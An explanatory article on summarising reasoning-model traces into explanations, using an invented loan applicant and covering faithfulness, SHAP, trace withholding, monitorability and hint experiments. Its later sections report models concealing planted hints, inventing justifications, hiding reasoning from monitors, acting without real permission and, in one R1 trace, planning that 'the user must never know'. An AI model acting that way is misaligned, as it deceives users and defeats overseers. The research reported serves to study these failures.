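# Turning a Model's Reasoning into Short Explanations People Can Use

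## What is a reasoning trace, and who needs an explanation?

A language model is a program that generates text, and a reasoning model is a language model that writes working notes before it answers. Researchers call these notes the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. The notes can be many pages long, but people affected by a model's output, or responsible for it, usually want a few sentences on why the model produced that output. Research on explanations studies how to produce those sentences, from the trace or from some other record of the model's workings, and how to tell whether they are true and useful. These explanations matter most when a decision has serious consequences for someone, as in medicine, criminal justice and lending.

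Dana, an invented applicant, wants a mortgage. She earns €4,000 a month. The mortgage would cost €1,350 a month and she already pays €450 on a car loan, so debt payments would take 45 percent of her income. The bank's guideline is 40 percent, though it regularly lends above that when the rest of the file is good. She has held her job for fourteen months and has never missed a payment, and one of her payslips shows a bonus. The bank's software recommends refusal, and the bank refuses. A decision that goes against the person concerned is usually called an adverse decision.

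### How a model comes to write notes

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in everything written so far, computes one more token, adds it to the end and starts again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". Each pass through the model can do only a limited amount of computation, and the growing text is the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next. A model that must open its reply with "approve" or "refuse" therefore has a single pass in which to weigh Dana's whole file. If it first writes that 450 and 1,350 make 1,800, the 1,800 is there for later passes to use.

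Levy and colleagues compare a model producing a reasoning trace to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add only one word to the board in each interval. They would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and do a good deal of arithmetic in their head without recording it, so someone else could easily misread the board.

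Reasoning models routinely write such notes. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model uses them to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop paths that fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, gives their length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

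A model generates the trace and the answer in the same loop, and only a pair of markers separates them in the raw output. As *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) explains, one marker opens the reasoning, another closes it, and the answer follows. The two differ more in purpose, because developers train the answer to be a correct solution that a person or another program can read, while the trace only has to help produce it. Training methods that reward only the final answer don't require the trace to make sense to a human reader.

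Levy and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace should not be read as an account of why the model answered as it did. They use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and in which each number follows from the earlier ones by a fixed formula. A program that writes out the sequence needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. But "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain 42, because the list gives the results of the steps and omits the steps themselves. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more mildly that a trace that helps the model reach its answer is better evidence than an appealing explanation written afterward, but becomes an explanation of the decision only once someone has tested it. Both positions rule out taking the trace at face value, and experiments have found traces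 that omit what changed the model's answer.

### Five texts about one refusal

Suppose Dana's bank uses a reasoning model to assess applications. There could be at least five different texts about the bank's refusal, and people easily confuse them.

| Text | Who writes it, and when | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model, before its answer | "Bonus on one payslip only, leave it out. 1,800 of 4,000 is 45%, over the 40. Exception? Job only 14 months..." |
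| Answer | The model, after the trace | "Recommendation: refuse." |
| Trace summary | Often a second model, working from the trace | "The model ignored a one-off bonus, put debt payments at 45% of income and saw no grounds for an exception." |
| Post-hoc explanation | A person or a program, once the answer is fixed | "We refused your application because your debt payments would take too much of your income." |
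| Self-explanation | The model that gave the answer, in the text it shows the user | "I recommend refusal because debt payments would reach 45% of income and the applicant's job is recent." |

A trace summary condenses the trace, and for the largest commercial models it is often the only version a user can get. Anthropic's interface returns a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw trace. A summary can still be much longer than the answer. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, the model names the capital of France in a six-word answer, and the summary of its reasoning runs to about seventy-five words. An accurate summary of the trace can also be wrong about the decision if the trace was wrong about it.

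The last two rows of the table overlap. "Post-hoc" describes when an explanation is written and "self-explanation" describes who writes it, so a model's explanation of an answer it has already given is both. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) applies "post-hoc" more broadly, to any auxiliary method that explains a model after training. The narrower sense, an explanation written to justify a particular answer after it is given, matters more for Dana. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) uses "reasoning representation" for the form in which a user sees a trace, such as a plan or a list of subproblems, to distinguish it from the trace itself.

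*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes an explanation, the information a system provides about the cause of its decision, from an interpretation, the understanding a person gains from that information. By these definitions, a bank could send Dana a complete explanation that doesn't help her understand its decision.

### Plausible and faithful

The field's two most important terms describe different ways an explanation can be good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still uses nearly the same definitions and warns that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and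 persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the output.

Dana's letter could be such a case. It gives her debt payments as the reason, which sounds right, since 45 percent is more than 40. Suppose a tester resubmits her file with the debt payments cut to 30 percent of income, and the model still refuses. The tester then restores the debts and changes only the postcode, and the model approves. Her postcode decided the case, so the letter's explanation is false. If she believes it, she may spend her savings on clearing the car loan, apply again and be refused again. Reading the letter more carefully would not have helped her, because every figure behind it is correct. A letter that named the postcode would have been faithful, but she might well have found it hard to believe.

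Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes is the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation, since the judge will act on it. They also conclude that people cannot assess faithfulness by inspecting explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. The tester in Dana's case instead made progress by changing the inputs and watching the output.

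They also think faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it always loses something, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. This matters for a two-sentence refusal letter, which could never be completely faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for faithfulness and argued that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are right. The 2026 thesis still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem.

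### When the model writes no trace

Many credit decisions involve no reasoning trace. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held with 13 banks. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of questions about their data and produce a score. The annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), adds that none of the 13 reported using generative AI for credit scoring. The banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. The sample is small, the banks described themselves, and the supervisors warn against generalising from it. The workshops also date from the summer of 2025, so practice may have changed. But a lender that scores applicants with decision trees has no reasoning trace to summarise,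 so it has to base its explanations on something else.

It usually starts from a feature attribution, a list of numbers for how far each input pushed the prediction up or down. Say a second bank scores Dana from 0 to 100 and lends from 50 upwards. Its average applicant scores 70 and Dana scores 37. The attribution accounts for the gap:

- debt payments at 45 percent of income: −30
- fourteen months in the job: −8
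- no missed payments: +5

The commonest method for computing such numbers is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on a result from game theory. The inputs are like players in a game whose payout is the prediction, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) puts it, and the method divides the payout fairly among them. In symbols,

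$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and each $\phi_i$ is the contribution of one input. For Dana that is 37 = 70 − 30 − 8 + 5.

SHAP finds the contributions by starting from the average score, adding one fact about Dana at a time and recording how far the score moves. The order can matter. If her debts are added first, they lower the score by 26. If her short time in the job is added first, it lowers the score by 4 and the debts then lower it by another 34, because this model treats heavy debts as worse in a new job. SHAP therefore averages over every possible order. Three inputs have six orders, and the debts come before the job in half of them, so the debts' contribution is the average of −26 and −34, which is −30. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive attribution meets three conditions. The contributions must add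 up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input whose influence grows from one model to another must not get a smaller contribution. Calculating the exact values takes a lot of computation, so software approximates them, sometimes by assuming that the inputs are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

Few applicants could do much with "−30", so developers have begun to use a language model to turn the numbers into prose, called an attribution narrative. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a loan refusal. They gave GPT-4 the applicant's credit score of 580, income of $28,000, debt of $10,000 and length of employment, with SHAP values of −0.35, −0.25, −0.15 and +0.10 respectively. The resulting text correctly names the credit score as the most influential factor, but adds that it "contributed -0.35 to the decision",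 which a bank customer has no way to judge. When asked about a higher income, GPT-4 suggested that the effect might disappear or turn positive at around $50,000. The SHAP values don't support that figure, because they describe only the prediction the loan model made. Someone would have to run that model again to learn what a different income would do.

### Four readers

Dana is the obvious reader of an explanation. She may want to contest the refusal or to change the outcome next time, and these call for different information. To contest it, she needs the facts the bank relied on, so she can check whether the record still lists a loan she has paid off or the model ignored a bonus she gets every year. To change the outcome, she needs to know what she can change and roughly by how much. Clearing the car loan, for instance, would bring her debt payments down to 34 percent of income. Learning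 that her age counted against her wouldn't help her change the outcome, though it might matter greatly to a complaint. Arya and colleagues expect a refused applicant to want the main reasons and a few things that could be different. In some places the law requires lenders to give reasons, but lenders also have a motive to hold back, because, as Tomsett and colleagues point out, they may fear an applicant who understands the system well enough to game it.

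The loan officer has to decide whether to let the recommendation stand, so it helps to know what the model left out or weighed oddly. If the officer can see that the model ignored the bonus, one call to Dana's employer may settle the matter. Arya and colleagues suggest showing officers earlier applicants who resemble the current one. For a refusal, the most useful cases would be similar people whom the bank accepted. All this assumes that the officer can overrule the model. In the lending example that Tomsett and colleagues describe, customer-facing staff pass on decisions whose logic more senior employees have set. The ECB's annex reports that in some cases the "human in the loop" only explained the credit decision to customers when asked. An officer in that position needs the same explanation as Dana, and it has to hold up when she asks questions.

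An auditor, perhaps from a financial regulator, asks whether the rule the bank applies is lawful. The auditor needs what Arya and colleagues call a global explanation, which describes the whole model's behaviour, rather than a local one, which explains a single prediction. Dana's letter is almost useless as evidence on whether the bank discriminates by postcode, and a thousand such letters would be little better if every one cited debts. The auditor has to look at the pattern of approvals and refusals across many applicants, and at what happens to the output when only the postcode changes.

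The developer wants to know where the model fails. Arya and colleagues say this includes learning where it is more or less confident, and Tomsett and colleagues add that a developer may also be working on bias, safety or efficiency. The developer is also the only reader with the time and training to go through full traces. If the remark about leaving out the bonus appears in hundreds of files from people with irregular pay, the developer has found a fault to correct. Dana can use that remark too, but she doesn't need the pages around it.

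## Why are people not shown the raw trace?

If the model at Dana's bank comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, the bank probably can't read its trace either, because both companies give customers only a summary. They withhold the trace because rivals can train their own models on it, and because developers want traces to stay useful for spotting misbehaviour. Traces are also hard to read, but that alone would only justify hiding them behind a button marked "show everything".

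### Notes that are hard to read

A trace includes the attempts a model discarded as well as those it kept. Suppose the bonus on Dana's payslip was €500. The model might first include the bonus, which puts her income at €4,500 and her debt payments at exactly 40 percent of it, within the guideline. It might then drop the bonus because it appears only once, recalculate with €4,000, check the result twice and move on to her job history. A developer used to reading traces would know that the later figure replaced the earlier one, but Dana could easily take the earlier one as proof that she qualified.

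Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, measured how people cope with such notes. They used questions about events that overlap in time. One question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks who else employed him while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The researchers prepared four kinds of text to go with the answers:

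- raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose traces anyone can read, kept only where R1 answered correctly
- summaries of those traces, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote under an instruction to stay below 100 words
- post-hoc explanations, for which GPT-4o-mini received the question, the trace and the answer, and had to explain the answer clearly and concisely
- rule-based traces, in which a program named the type of overlap and copied out the fact that settles the question, so that they were correct by construction

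The researchers then fine-tuned four small models, which means they trained them further on new examples. Each example paired a question with one kind of text and the correct answer. There were 3,798 questions for training and 950 for testing. R1's raw traces produced the most accurate version of every model except Qwen3-8B, one of the two larger ones. Summaries and post-hoc explanations generally did less well, and the rule-based traces did worse still.

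Separately, 100 people recruited online rated the texts from 1 to 5. Each person saw five questions with their answers and one kind of text, and 25 people read each kind.

| | R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Rule-based trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Found it consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
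| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

(The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole-number ratings can't be 3.46, so they are probably averages.)

R1's traces came last on every measure. Their readers still leaned slightly towards saying that they could follow the steps, with a score of 3.46, which is above the middle of the scale. R1's traces differed more from the other explanations in how tiring readers found them. The rule-based traces scored best for clarity, but readers of the summaries reported less effort and frustration.

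The study gives qualified support for showing people something other than the raw trace. Bhambri and colleagues report significance tests that compare R1's traces only with the rule-based ones. The comparison between a trace and its summary, which matters more for Dana, rests on the scores of two groups of 25. The paper also labels two of its questions "faithfulness", but they ask whether the text has gaps and whether it fits the facts in the question. A reader can answer both without knowing how the model reached its answer. Text that people find easy also may not help them notice a wrong answer, and other experiments have tested directly whether it does.

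A trace can also be easy to read but have little to do with the answer. For *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same three researchers trained two of the small models on rule-based traces, some correct and some deliberately wrong, always followed by the right answer. Correct traces led to correct answers on only 28 percent of the test problems, and wrong traces did not consistently lower accuracy. One model trained on wrong traces picked out a man's job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959 as the relevant fact. It then gave the correct answer, the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. The trace is short and clear, but it doesn't explain the answer. These were very small models trained on unusual material, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in a commercial model.

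Some newer models add another obstacle, which is clipped wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the company's GPT-6 Astra model, prints traces from three models working on the same physics problem. GPT-5.5 writes "Need comply. But analysis can be minimal. Need solve." The trace of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, ends in a single line of symbols:

$$20\times\ln(3)\div\ln(3\div 2)\approx 54.2 \rightarrow (A)$$

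That line contains a complete solution, but only someone who already knew the physics could follow it. The examples come from a test in which the models had instructions about how to write their traces, so their usual traces may be easier to read. Still, the examples suggest that shortening a trace won't necessarily make it readable.

### Notes that rivals can train on

The fine-tuning experiment with R1's traces was a small case of distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An answer such as "refuse" gives a student little to imitate, whereas a trace includes the steps that led to it, such as adding up the debts, dividing by income, questioning the bonus and looking for grounds for an exception. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls traces "a prime target"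 for companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) explains that a company selling a reasoning model gives away valuable intellectual property when it returns long traces, and lets competitors reproduce the model's abilities cheaply. Companies therefore have an incentive to summarise traces or otherwise restrict what users can get from the model.

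The companies put more weight on safety. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a developer who copies a model's abilities this way may not build safeguards to match. Anthropic estimates that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) calls a model's internal record of working through a task "protected reasoning". OpenAI says this record can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model.

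OpenAI went further in November. *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents distillation as a safety issue and explains why exact reasoning traces need protection for the sake of cybersecurity. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the company trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries. Bhambri and colleagues similarly found that, on much easier questions, raw traces were usually better training material than summaries of the same traces.

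Two separate experiments support the commercial reason. The safety argument is narrower and is strongest for abilities such as finding flaws in software. A trace about Dana's debts wouldn't help anyone break into a computer. A rival could still learn general habits of reasoning from enough traces like hers, but that would mainly harm the company that sells the model.

Not everyone in the field treats distillation as an attack. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a commentary on the dispute, argues that ordinary distillation is an industry standard and that most startups and research groups with modest resources have probably distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini models to some extent. But it accepts that nobody should be able to get at information a developer didn't mean to reveal, such as reasoning traces. The disagreement is about the use of published outputs, so resolving it is unlikely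 to give people access to the traces.

Fear of distillation also affects how informative a summary can be. The more steps a summary preserves, the more an auditor can check and a rival can copy. A company worried about copying therefore has a reason to leave steps out, even when readers would tolerate the extra detail.

### Notes that developers want to monitor

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models which "think" in human language give developers an unusual opportunity, because a person or a second model can check the trace for an intention to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go undetected. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

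Penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can stop the trace from revealing how it reasons. Suppose a bank complains that traces keep mentioning applicants' postcodes, and the developer penalises every trace that does. The model might learn to stop using postcodes, or it might learn to keep using them without mentioning them, which avoids the penalty just as well. In the second case, the bank would have cleaner traces but no warning that postcodes still affected its decisions.

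OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the traces of its most advanced models, and restated this in March 2026 in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Hiding traces makes the commitment easier to keep, because once customers read them, traces become part of the product, and a company will be tempted to train them to sound polite and competent. But a company could publish its traces and still refuse to train them for appearance, so this is a weaker reason for hiding them than the fear of distillation.

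It is also unclear how long untouched traces will remain good evidence. The March publication tested whether models can shape their traces on request, for instance by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. None of the 13 models succeeded more than 15.4 percent of the time. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep capital letters out of its traces may also be unable to disguise their content. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9 percent of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, so this ability can evidently grow even when traces are left alone.

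*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a stage of training that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A trace would score well if, for example, someone who had read it could predict "refuse" much better than someone who hadn't. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The paper tests this on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful, in one case by compressing them, and monitoring improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the training made the final answer depend more on the trace. If the method also works in the largest models, developers will have less reason to treat every kind of training on traces as harmful.

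### Who sees what

According to O'Shei, OpenAI also now scans the instructions its models send to outside software for leaked pieces of the trace. OpenAI and Anthropic both control the account of their models' reasoning that customers see, and customers cannot compare it with the original trace.

If a model's weights can be downloaded, however, anyone who runs it on their own computers can read everything it generates. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released this way in 2025, generate a trace, a summary and an answer, and Bhambri and colleagues note that the summary is the part meant for people. A bank that wanted a complete record of how its software handled Dana's application could get one by running such a model, though it would then have to write or check the summaries itself.

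OpenAI and some outside testers do read the raw traces of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI's automated monitors check Astra's traces for signs of misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Before Astra's release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version for three days and could see its traces on two of them. Apollo had not had that access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. The UK's AI Security Institute also used raw traces. It reported, for example, that Astra sometimes noted in its trace that a message was automated but went ahead as if a person had given permission, which the final answer alone might not have revealed.

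### The case for the full record

O'Shei objects to OpenAI's restrictions on behalf of the people who use its models for long, complicated tasks. They pay for the tokens in the trace, and they need the trace to find out what happened at each step. O'Shei concedes that traces aren't completely reliable, but says they are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and that someone who notices in time can stop the process from doing damage.

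OpenAI's own evidence supports much of this. In the tests described in its system card, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the traces was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). It's hard to argue that a record so useful to the developer would be of no use to its customers.

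OpenAI's monitoring doesn't replace a customer's own, because OpenAI monitors for models that exceed their authority or evade controls, and a model that wrongly ignores a bonus does neither. Dana's loan officer might read in a summary that the model had left out a one-off bonus, and think nothing of it. The trace would also show that with the bonus her debt payments came to exactly 40 percent of her income, so the refusal might depend on whether she gets the bonus regularly. The summary is accurate, but it omits this detail, which would have made the officer call her employer.

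Deciding separately whether to keep a trace and who can see it eases much of the conflict. Forty pages of notes would be hard for Dana to read, but the bank could still have a copy for its files. Giving traces to every customer would risk distillation, but an auditor could inspect a sample under an arrangement like Apollo's with OpenAI. Neither step would interfere with monitoring, as long as the developer didn't start training the model to produce traces that please the auditor.

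### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Access to the trace helps only if the model writes its reasoning down. On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique is called recurrent depth, and models that use it are also called looped transformers.

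*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains "depth" as how far a model can think in a single step. An ordinary model passes its data through its layers once for each token it writes. A looped model repeats some of those layers several times before it writes the token, and the results of each round stay inside the model as numbers. If the person at the whiteboard in Levy and colleagues' comparison had a minute between words instead of ten seconds, they could do more in their head and write less on the board. Similarly, a looped model assessing Dana's application could add 450 and 1,350 and compare the total with her income without writing 1,800.

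OpenAI used the technique in only part of Astra. According to Kahn, it is attractive because it needs less computing power for each request. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the report by saying that the company cared deeply about monitoring traces. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. Other OpenAI researchers joined in criticising the report as alarmist, and the company said it had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

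Many of the critics were more worried about later models than about Astra. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), the danger was that OpenAI could now increase the looping massively if it chose to. Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt feared that a model might eventually do all or nearly all of its reasoning in this hidden form. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was a co-author of the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how well people could monitor their models.

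The system card, published on the day of release, shows that Astra's traces are shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol in OpenAI's tests, mostly because its short traces omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when traces are longer. The UK's AI Security Institute measured what Astra can do with no trace by giving it mathematics problems to solve in a single step, with difficulty rated by time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that ability can do a good deal of work without writing it down, and adding up an applicant's debts is far easier than those problems.

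It is less clear how much of this is due to recurrent depth. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over the style of its traces, but how much the model can do without a trace is a separate question. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a trace. So does making the underlying model better at predicting text, which developers try to do in every generation. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. This evidence supports both Pachocki's view that the problem doesn't depend on the architecture alone and the critics' view that the architecture can add to it.

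The final answer may explain some of what the trace leaves out. In one set of health questions in the system card, the testers added a patient's opinion that shifted Astra's answers. Astra's traces tended to give reasons that looked independent of the opinion, but its final answers acknowledged using it more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Still, a short or empty trace leaves the people who write summaries with little or nothing to condense. If the model at Dana's bank writes nothing before "Recommendation: refuse", the bank would have to ask the model for its reasons afterwards, or change the figures in her file and see when the recommendation changes.

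## Does the text a model writes about its reasoning say why it decided?

Dana's bank relies on text that the model wrote about itself, whether the bank works from a trace or asks the model for its reasons afterwards. A summary can't restore what that text leaves out, so it makes sense to test the text before shortening it. Researchers do this by changing something the model reads and checking whether its text accounts for the effect. Many of their results are discouraging, but a large study from 2026 gives good reason to think that models' explanations are worth having.

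### Planting a hint

In April 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, by slipping them hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers ask a question without a hint and record the answer, say D.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to another option, say C. One hint cites a Stanford professor who favours that option. Another puts the answer into made-up data about the question. A third tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the system, gives it the answer and leaves it to decide whether to use it.
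3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed. A model can also switch by chance, so the test needs many questions.
4. The researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Suppose a tester tried this at Dana's bank with a model that had recommended approving her. The tester adds a line to her file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model now recommends refusal. Its trace discusses only her debt payments, which are 45 percent of her income. That figure is correct, but it was the same when the model recommended approval.

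In Anthropic's test, when the models had used the hint, Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

On average, the traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Length may not be the cause either, because both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which tend to need longer traces. Still, a loan officer shouldn't assume that a long trace is complete.

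Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its trace and so reveal more in it. Claude did mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. They often invented a justification instead. In one of Anthropic's examples, a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer came with a hint that pointed to fish, which is wrong. The model argued for fish at length and never mentioned the hint.

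Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment has limits. Quiz questions with planted hints are unlike most real tasks, and the models came from only two developers. The questions were easy enough that the models could answer them without working anything out in the trace. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the reasoning it actually uses, but deciding on Dana's application is not a hard task.

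### How much the rate varies

The figures of 25 and 39 percent don't hold for every model and test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's share was 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent in Anthropic's test.

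Young suggests three reasons for the gap. The new hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the language model that judged the traces used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The choice of judge affects the measured rate. That judge found acknowledgment in 69.7 percent of all cases, while a second method, which searched for telltale phrases before using other models, found it in 82.6 percent. A developer who advertises a faithfulness score would need to say which hints and which judge produced it.

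How often traces acknowledged a hint also varied widely with the kind of hint. They acknowledged a claim of unauthorised access 79.4 percent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 percent and a claim about the model's own earlier answer 35.5 percent. A note in Dana's file saying that the bank's software refused her last year would resemble this last kind of hint.

Young found no consistent link across models between trace length and the rate of acknowledgment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had one of the shortest typical traces, at 951 tokens, and the second-highest rate of acknowledgment. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest, at 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth for acknowledgment. Anthropic compared long and short traces from the same model, so the two results don't conflict. Neither suggests that a bank would get more faithful traces by choosing a model that writes more.

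A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compares the trace with the answer that follows it in 10,506 cases from the same data. It uses keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized" to detect mentions of the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

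In more than half the cases, the trace contained a sign of the hint that the answer lacked. For gpt-oss-120b, keywords appeared in 93 percent of the traces and in none of the 819 answers.

The table probably overstates the problem. A long trace has more chances to contain a keyword, and some of the keywords, such as "pattern" and "evaluation", are common words. The instructions also asked the models only to select one answer, and a reply that does little more than name an option won't mention a professor. Still, the figures are a reason for a bank to work from the trace when it has one, because the few sentences the model shows the user may leave out a factor that the trace would have revealed.

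### Writing a thought into the trace

The hint experiments test for influences missing from the trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted an influence into the trace, then asked the model to explain its answer.

The researchers started with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list has an item that almost always appears, in this case Einstein. They wrote a sentence into the trace as if the model had generated it, then let the model continue. The "plausible" insertion is an instruction to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups have misused his name, and the "extreme" one is an instruction to avoid him because he is human and the model hates humans.

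For each request, three models each produced 100 lists with no insertion, 100 with a plausible insertion and 100 with an extreme one, for 45,000 lists in total. After each of the 30,000 lists with insertions, the researchers asked the model why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
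|---|---|---|---|
| Item in the list, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item in the list, plausible insertion | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item in the list, extreme insertion | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Disclosure, plausible insertion | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Disclosure, extreme insertion | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The top three rows show that text in the trace can change the answer, so a trace is more than commentary on a decision already made. But the sentences that Hao and colleagues inserted were closer to orders than to reasoning, so their experiment doesn't show that every step in a normal trace affects the outcome. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, found a related effect with ordinary traces. They removed any stated answer from a trace and gave the rest to other models. On medical calculations, sharing such a trace, or one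 assembled from several models' sentences, raised agreement between the models from 25 percent to as much as 66 percent, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers.

When asked about the missing item, the models usually gave a reason other than the inserted one. If Einstein was missing, they might claim to have wanted a range of fields, or scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century. One of R1's traces restates the inserted reason, plans a more respectable one and adds that "the user must never know". The reply to the user then explains that Einstein's main work came early in the century.

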